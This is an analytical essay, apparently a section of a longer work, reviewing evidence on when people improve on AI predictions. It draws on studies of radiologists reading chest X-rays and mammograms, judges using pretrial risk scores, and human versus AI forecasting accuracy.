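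Better evidence that the radiologists had useful information to add comes from a formula that combined the AI's prediction with the probability from a radiologist who had the patient's history but hadn't seen the AI's prediction. The formula reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, and would outperform 86% of the radiologists. The gain looks smaller for each finding separately. For airspace opacity, the AI alone outperforms 69% of radiologists and the formula outperforms 71%.

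### Two mistakes in using the AI

To explain why the AI didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists change their minds:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds before seeing it.

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that part by training a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided probabilities.

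They then compared three versions of the model. The version that assumes complete correlation neglect fitted by far the best. In that version, *b* is 0.26 and *d* is 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve, and nearly full weight to their own opinion.

Under-weighting the AI can't do harm by itself. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20%, and the AI's new evidence should multiply the odds by 9, raising the probability to 69%. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and ends up at 31%. This changes the decision only if the action threshold is between 20% and 31%. Since 69% is above any such threshold, the new decision is the right one. The same is true when the AI's evidence lowers the probability. Someone who under-weights the AI therefore misses some chances to improve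 but never switches to a worse decision. Someone who over-weights it can cross a threshold that the evidence doesn't justify crossing.

(This argument requires *d* to be exactly 1. With a *d* of 0.88, a radiologist also drifts slightly towards 50%, which turns a probability of 5% into 7% and can do a little harm.)

Correlation neglect can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, which is close to the rate in the experiment. A radiologist notices a shadow and estimates a 60% probability of an opacity, then sees that the AI gives 30%. On its own, the AI's 30% is evidence for an opacity because it is twice the base rate. A radiologist who uses the estimated weights would therefore go up from 60% to 64%. But the AI's prediction already reflects the same shadow. If shadows like this usually get a much higher score when there is an opacity, a score of 30% should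 make the radiologist less confident.

The data show this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities, on average, than those who didn't, while a perfect reasoner would have given lower ones. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight:

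| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of cases | Actual change in error | Change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Averaged over all the cases, the AI's predictions barely changed the radiologists' error, while perfect use of them would have reduced it by about 0.077, or roughly a third. Misuse therefore cancelled almost all of the potential benefit. But part of that reduction would probably come from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities, which weren't calibrated as a perfect reasoner's would be.

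The evidence for correlation neglect is stronger than the evidence for under-weighting. The estimate of 0.26 uses the radiologists' unaided probabilities as reported. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated them first, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore push them further in the wrong direction in the cases where they already misread its evidence.

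### Dividing the X-rays between radiologists and the AI

If radiologists can't correct these mistakes, a hospital might do better to choose who reads each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which of three options is best for each AI score: the AI alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction, or a radiologist who does. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They estimated from the treatment recommendations that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm about half as bad as a miss, which implies an action threshold of 1/3.

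For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, up to about 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The AI should still decide the other 49%, however costly a miss is, because it makes better decisions on them. Compared with sending every patient to a radiologist, this arrangement reduces the loss from wrong decisions and saves $4.90 per patient.

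Radiologists using the AI get so few cases because they rarely do better than both the AI alone and radiologists without it. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did even better. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without its prediction.

If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, there would be no reason to hide the AI's prediction from them. Even then, if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because what the radiologist saw would be unlikely to change the decision enough to justify the $10. The boundary-regret test found the same effect on other chest X-rays.

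The exact percentages are unlikely to apply elsewhere. The classifier dates from 2019 and uses only the image, so a newer one might take over more cases, or its uncertain cases might be different ones. The analysis also treats one finding at a time. If the AI can settle whether a patient has an opacity but a person needs to check the heart, the X-ray still goes to a radiologist and the hospital saves much less time. Radiologists who know they get only the difficult cases might also read them differently.

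### Which radiologists gain

Although the average effect was zero, results varied widely between radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for what distinguished those who improved, using the same 227 radiologists but fifteen findings instead of two. Martin converted each probability to a yes or a no, and found that the radiologists agreed with the specialists 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it.

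In an earlier experiment that Martin co-authored, online participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21. The less accurate participants gained more from an AI, and so did those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time but 98% confident on average is overconfident and may reject good advice.

Martin found the same pattern among the radiologists. Among those with similar confidence gaps, radiologists whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more from the AI. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists whose confidence gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.5 points more. Accuracy alone was a weaker predictor of the gain (p = 0.052).

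These differences are small, and the one for confidence could easily have been due to chance when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration, or only the readings where the radiologist had the clinical history, as they usually would at work. A hospital shouldn't yet use such a test to decide who gets an AI. Still, the result fits the idea that people need to know how good their own judgement is before they can tell when to change it.

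### Experience on the job

The radiologists in the experiment were new to the AI and might have used it better with more experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 CT scans. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and highlights the suspicious area.

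In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then stayed about the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't yet tell whether the radiologists learned from experience that the AI was usually right or stopped checking so carefully. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is mildly reassuring. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags after years of use, while others accepted nearly all.

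Follow-up scans give only weak evidence about who was right. Among patients who had a second scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI hadn't flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of the second scans that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may still have been right, because treatment could have dissolved the clot in the meantime. Also, only 3.8% of patients came back for a second scan, and they were probably not typical.

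Long use of an AI could also erode what people know. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of colonoscopy, where doctors look for precancerous growths called adenomas. After doctors got used to working with an AI, the share of unaided examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else might have caused the drop. If the AI caused it, a hospital that audits its doctors a few years after introducing an AI could find that they have less to add than before.

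### Breast screening in Sweden

A large trial in Sweden had much better results. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, which takes a lot of time from specialists who are in short supply. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with an AI.

In the AI group that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score from 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. They were told to recall the women with the highest 1% of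 scores for more tests unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

The same sixteen radiologists read for both groups. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so differences in reader skill between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

In the interim results, which covered 80,033 women, the AI reduced the number of readings by 44.3%. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

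| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The sensitivity figures count interval cancers as missed. The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not, with a confidence interval running from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise in interval cancers of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

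The extra detection may be less valuable than it appears from the sensitivity figures. Screening with the AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more, so many of the 76 were probably slow-growing. Finding these early could save lives, or it could lead to overdiagnosis, in which patients are treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. As Sánchez points out, the trial didn't measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis.

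Still, at worst the AI group did about as well as the double-reading group on interval cancers, with little more than half the work. That makes a strong case for the Swedish arrangement over double reading.

### Why the Swedish results were better

Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists who had an AI with radiologists who didn't, and with the AI alone. The Swedish trial compared a whole system of reading with an older system. Because it had no group in which the AI decided alone, it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, so it isn't evidence against full deference.

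*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a mammography AI working alone on 115,973 past cases. The AI would have found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. But it would have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with 5.5%. That is 10 more recalls per 1,000 women for fewer than 2 more cancers. In the Swedish trial, where radiologists used AI, the AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected. The AI systems, the women and the comparisons all differed, but the contrast suggests that radiologists may still be useful for dismissing an AI's false alarms.

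The AI also did a different job in Sweden. Much of its effect on the workload came from deciding which mammograms needed a second radiologist, which doesn't require anyone to combine two probabilities. The instruction about the top 1% also specified how much weight radiologists should give the AI in those cases, so they didn't have to decide that themselves.

The marks may have helped too, because a radiologist can look at a marked spot and judge it directly, while a probability of 30% for an entire X-ray gives them no specific spot to check. The colonoscopy trials in Sánchez's review support this idea. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when an AI pointed out possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without the AI.

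The AI's information may also have overlapped less with the radiologists' information. Lång and colleagues report that the developers trained the Swedish AI on more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, and that the training data included earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. An AI that learns from radiologists' misses is more likely to give them information they don't already have.

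Cancer is also rare in screening, so for most women the AI can be confident that there is none. In the chest X-ray experiment, that was the situation in which its predictions helped. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how much the mix of cases can matter. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
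|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test with AI | 75% | 86% |

In the test, radiologists recalled far more women than the original readers of the same images, presumably because they saw cancers so often. With the AI, which its developers had set up for ordinary screening, they recalled fewer women, though still more than the original readers. Sensitivity fell, which on its own would suggest that the AI did harm, but the total number of errors also fell, from 196 to 148. We can infer little from either result about the AI's effect in a normal clinic, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

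The Swedish trial changed so many things at once that it can't show which of them mattered. My best guess is that sorting the mammograms saved the time and the marks helped radiologists find the extra cancers.

### When the AI has the patient's history too

In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists' clearest advantage over the classifier was that they could read the patients' notes. Current models can read text as well as images, so this advantage may not last. To test this, researchers could give an AI and radiologists the same X-rays and notes, then check whether the radiologists' opinions still improve the AI's predictions. The question is still open, but several recent studies provide relevant evidence.

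The notes seem to help human readers only a little. *CheXthought* (2026) is a collection of readers' step-by-step reasoning about 50,312 chest X-rays. For about half of these images, at least one reader mentioned the clinical context and at least one didn't. On average, those who mentioned it were 1.38 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't on the same image. They were more accurate on 29.4% of the images and less accurate on 26.7%. Readers chose whether to mention the context, so even this small difference may exist only because careful readers mention more.

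*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that software can often predict what an X-ray will show from summaries of the patient's earlier hospital stays, without the image. Image classifiers also did worse on patients whose history suggested a high risk, possibly because they do well on other patients partly by picking up signs of the history from the image. If so, a classifier would add less than its accuracy suggests when the doctor has read the notes and already knows that history. But high-risk patients' X-rays may instead be harder to read.

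A model that has the notes may still use them badly. *MC-CXR* (2026) is a benchmark for cases where clinical context disrupts a model's reading of a chest X-ray. An AI with the history could make mistakes similar to the radiologists'.

Sánchez describes a randomised trial outside radiology in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Doctors without it scored 74%, doctors with it scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. Judged by these scores, deferring fully to GPT-4 would have been by far the best policy, and today's models are considerably stronger.

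But doctors working from written cases know nothing about the patient that isn't in the text. Someone had already examined the patient, asked the questions and decided which answers to record. The trial shows that doctors can lose their advantage once this information is written down, but it doesn't measure how much they would add if they saw the patient themselves.

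## Evidence from bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can release them on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, demand a deposit (money bail), or keep them in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again (misconduct).

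Most of these scores are simple. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, adds up points for the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial scores that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, well below the chest X-ray classifier's 0.85. A judge could therefore know a lot that would improve the prediction. They might notice remorse or a gang tattoo, or read in the police report what happened. But judges also notice things that predict very little, such as a defendant's manner, and they get tired.

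### Misconduct that nobody can observe

When a judge detains a defendant the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether the defendant would have turned up in court. If the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the court records the outcome. Because of this selective labels problem, a court's files can't show directly whether judges were right to detain people the algorithm would have released.

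Testing the algorithm only on defendants whom judges released can overstate its performance. If the judges have any skill, the low-score defendants they released were safer than the low-score defendants they detained, so the released defendants' outcomes partly reflect the judges' skill as well as the algorithm's.

Courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random offer a way round this, because every judge then gets a similar mix of defendants and some judges are more lenient than others. In a made-up court, each judge gets 1,250 defendants, of whom 1,000 have low scores. Three of the judges treat their low-score defendants as follows:

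| Judge | Low-score defendants released | Misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| B | 800 | 88 | 11% |
| C | 900 | 108 | 12% |

The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point with every 100 extra releases. If that trend continues in a straight line, releasing all 1,000 low-score defendants and nobody else would give a rate of 13%, which is the right estimate for the algorithm. Pooling the three judges gives 266 cases among 2,400 released defendants, or 11.1%, which is too low because it ignores the trend.

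Judge D also releases 1,000 of 1,250 defendants, but a different 1,000, including some with high scores. Of these, 120 (12%) commit misconduct. Judge D looks worse than the algorithm if you use the pooled figure, but better if you use the correct one.

The comparison has to hold the number of releases fixed. Otherwise, a judge who released only the safest tenth of defendants would seem highly skilled. The comparison also assumes the straight line holds, which is fairly safe when some judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, but risky when none do.

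### Sixty-two judges and their algorithm

The best-known argument for algorithmic release rules is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and compared the releases it would have made with judges' actual decisions. The model did substantially better than judges working alone. This comparison didn't settle whether a judge who already has the model's score should be able to override it.

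Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this question in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025). Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detaining anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest, which was about 16% of defendants.

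The judges also received a report with details the algorithm doesn't use, such as the exact charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and a pretrial officer's warnings (for example, about a threat to a witness). They generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The city's cases therefore provide little evidence about what judges can learn by watching a defendant in court.

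The judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released. To find out whether these overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues repeated the straight-line estimate at many score cut-offs, which let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. This comparison relied heavily on random assignment. Without it, they could only assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

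With it, they estimated that 90% did worse. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The standard error is 0.5 points, so there is little doubt that overrides did harm overall.

They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. I would put much less weight on this estimate. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, and the estimated rate if everybody had been released is 14.7%. Since 83% of defendants were released, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, which would mean judges detained people who were less likely to do so than those they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, which gives the 9% a margin of error of about 12 points either way.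 The judges' choices may have been slightly better than random or much worse.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They also tended to do better on racial fairness, which Angelova and colleagues measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct.

We can't be sure that these better judges exist. The 10% estimate has a standard error of 6 points, and it fell to 5% when Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's algorithm with a model like Kleinberg's. Skill does seem to persist, since performance in the earlier and later halves of each judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. This shows that some judges are consistently better than others, but not that the best ones beat the algorithm.

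For the rest of their analysis, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a high-skill group, whose misconduct rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and a low-skill group, whose rates averaged 3.5 points above. The high-skill group included every judge with less than a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, so a judge who was probably worse could still qualify. Some of the group's lead is probably luck, because the same cases were used to group the judges and to measure their misconduct rates.

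### What the better judges did differently

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. For example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest.

To isolate the effect of private information, Angelova and colleagues trained one model to predict the decisions of high-skill judges and another to predict those of low-skill judges, using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models' decisions led to almost the same misconduct rates, both slightly above the algorithm's. But the real high-skill judges did better than their model, and the real low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from something the models didn't capture.

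High-skill judges made better use of some of the information in the pretrial reports. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts much misconduct. Low-skill judges were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and the low-skill ones put more on race. The survey differences are only borderline statistically significant because the sample is so small.

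The high-skill judges may also have succeeded partly by preventing misconduct instead of predicting it. They imposed drug and alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often than the low-skill judges, and supervision 13 points more often, while the low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who knows that a defendant has an addiction can use that private information to make release safer, even if the judge is no better at predicting who is dangerous.

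The low-skill judges were also more easily swayed by shocking cases. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case gives the judge almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates barely moved. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is of borderline statistical significance. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one for white defendants. Misconduct among those released didn't detectably change.

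### Recommendations and blame

A recommendation can change a judge's decision without giving the judge new information. Kentucky has used risk scores since 1976. The version in force from 2011 to 2013, described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, classed scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it kept calculating the scores the same way.

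Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. High-risk defendants got no new recommendation, so Albright used them to estimate what would have happened without one. Compared with them, lenient decisions for the other defendants rose by about 50%. The rise was about 40% for moderate-risk defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

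Under the new policy, judges were also supposed to consider the scores, which some had been ignoring, so the scores could have caused part of this rise. Albright estimated that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30 to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily have recognized as low-risk without a score.

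Albright's explanation is that judges can expect criticism when someone they release commits a crime, but if they were following an official recommendation, its designers share the responsibility. Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

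This makes override rates harder to interpret. A judge who has good reason to think a high-risk defendant is safe may still follow a recommendation to detain, because the judge alone would take the blame if the override went wrong. Judges who rarely override may therefore be wasting their private information.

However, changes in bail decisions don't always reduce the number of people in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Perhaps many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

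### Randomised trials

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the PSA's scores and recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from this trial on 1,891 first arrests.

Randomisation also gets round selective labels, and the algebra is short. Let *p* be the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released without cash bail. Let *m* be the share whom the judge releases and who then do so, and *d* the share who get cash bail. The judge makes *m* errors by releasing people wrongly. Of the defendants who get cash bail, *p* − *m* would have committed misconduct, so the other *d* − (*p* − *m*) got it unnecessarily. The total error rate is

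*m* + *d* − (*p* − *m*) = 2*m* + *d* − *p*.

Nobody can observe *p*, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, whether or not the judge sees the score. It therefore cancels out when you subtract one error rate from the other.

When judges saw the PSA, they went against its recommendation less often (in 25% of cases instead of 30%), but their error rate did not detectably change. Full deference to the PSA would have been worse. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how it would have done, but it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. They tried weights for unnecessary cash bail from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a wrongful release, and the data did not clearly favour the PSA at any of them. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, also did worse than the judges when given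 the same inputs as the PSA.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the result from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues didn't adjust the PSA's recommendations to match the judges' rate. In the cases where judges didn't see the PSA, it recommended cash bail for 37% of defendants and the judges imposed it on 25%. A stricter rule produces more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks defendants well by risk. The trial is good evidence against deferring to those recommendations, but it doesn't show that the judges were better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. A county could keep the scores and change the cut-off for recommending cash bail.

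In Utah, judges were stricter than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in four counties with 9,855 cases, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who didn't see the PSA released 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the PSA recommended this for 66% of them. Judges who saw the PSA released 24% without cash bail. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk scores have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

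### Judges with other aims

Whether Utah's extra releases were an improvement depends on what you think bail is for. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those who would do so only with it, those who would do so only without it, and those who would reoffend either way. A risk score describes only what happens after release, so it can't be used to distinguish defendants whom cash bail would keep out of trouble from those who would reoffend either way. Imai and colleagues varied how much weight they gave to the harm of each outcome. Seeing the PSA tended to look better as they gave more weight to the harm of imposing cash bail, and for many combinations of weights the data favoured neither seeing it nor going without it.

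This suggests an objection to calling 90% of judges worse than an algorithm. A judge might release a risky defendant because the defendant has small children at home, or worry far more about violence than about missed court dates. These deliberate choices can look like mistakes when judges are evaluated by total misconduct.

In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and officials tell them so explicitly. Angelova and colleagues also compared judges with the algorithm on other aims that judges might have. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only new arrests for violent crimes. Within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did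 worse.

None of these checks would detect a judge who makes exceptions for parents. But undisclosed leniency can't easily explain why low-skill judges detained more people after hearing about an unrelated crime, or why they worried so much about missing phone numbers. I think mistakes explain most of the gap, at least in this city. The objection would be much stronger at sentencing, where judges may legitimately consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk.

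### Who should keep the power to override

The city's overrides did harm on average, and by the estimates above, abolishing them would cut misconduct by 2.4 percentage points at the same release rates. One group of judges did 3.5 points worse than the algorithm and the other did 1.5 points better, which implies that the better group handled about 22% of the cases. Letting only that group override would cut misconduct by about 2.7 points. Most of this gain comes from stopping the weaker judges from overriding. Keeping the better judges' overrides adds at most 0.3 points, or less if some of their lead over the algorithm was luck.

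To get that extra gain, the city would need to know which judges are in the high-skill group. It can't tell from their override rates, experience, politics or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group, but this was the only personal characteristic tested that showed a clear relationship, so it may be a coincidence. It would also be unfair to restrict a judge because of a previous job.

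Track records are the remaining option, but the judges averaged only about 600 cases each over three and a half years, which Angelova and colleagues say is generally too few to assess individual judges reliably. A court could still start by restricting overrides by judges whose records are clearly worse than the algorithm's at the same release rate, and let the others keep overriding while it collects more cases.

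## Evidence from forecasting

Doctors and judges often have information about a case that the AI lacks, but people who forecast elections, wars or interest rates rarely do. Most of the evidence is in news reports and official statistics, and an AI with a search tool can read far more of it than any person. To improve on the AI's forecast, a person has to judge the same evidence better, know a place or an industry well, or know something that nobody has published.

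Private information can lose its value as soon as it becomes public. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give an example in *AIA Forecaster* from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that the AI model Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July. The market's probability of a release by the end of the year jumped to between 95% and 99%. An engineer who knew the schedule a week earlier would have had valuable private information, but the announcement made it almost worthless.

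### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If you give an event an 80% chance and it happens, you score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, you score 0.8² = 0.64. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower scores are better.

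Exaggerating a forecast worsens its expected Brier score, where lower is better. If the right probability is 80%, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while saying 100% gives 0.20. Even a perfect reasoner would average 0.16 on events like this, so the differences between good forecasters' scores tend to look small.

On 64 live questions, Alur and colleagues' system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.100 with a search tool and 0.361 without one, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%. The improvement with search shows how much of the relevant evidence was public and recent.

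### Where accuracy stands

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Tests of whether each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value means that the data can't distinguish two forecasters, which doesn't prove they are equal. The 95% confidence intervals also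 overlapped substantially, so the institute concluded that parity was more likely than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the human forecasts used in the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that these forecasts come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals.

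The age of the baseline also matters because the superforecasters and the newest AI systems have never answered the same questions. The benchmark compares them by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the questions answered, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

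The comparison is also biased in favor of the humans, because their baseline is the median forecast of several superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare this median with a single model. That objection is weaker now because Cassi's system also combines several models.

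A newer comparison avoids the problem of the old baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks ten professional forecasters the same questions as the AI systems (bots) in its tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of top bots against the professionals, where zero means that the two teams did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
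| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In summer 2026, the gap between professional forecasters and the best bots was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The large human lead that Metaculus had reported, and Good Judgment had cited, has practically disappeared, but only against the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

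The best AI systems and the best people are now about equally accurate on standard forecasting questions. Alexander (2026) agrees in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and expects the next problem to be finding out how far this extends to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle whether to combine

Suppose two forecasters each have one clue about an event with a 50% chance of happening. Each clue points the right way 70% of the time, so each forecaster says either 70% or 30% and has an average Brier score of 0.21.

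If a person and an AI have the same clue, combining their forecasts gains nothing. If they have different clues whose errors are independent, combining gains quite a lot. When both say 70%, the combined odds are (7/3)² to 1, or a probability of 84%. When one says 70% and the other 30%, the combined probability is 50%. Forecasts combined this way would have an expected Brier score of 0.181, compared with 0.21 for either forecaster alone (lower is better). The forecasters are equally accurate in both cases, so you can't tell which case you are in just from knowing that people and AI have reached parity.

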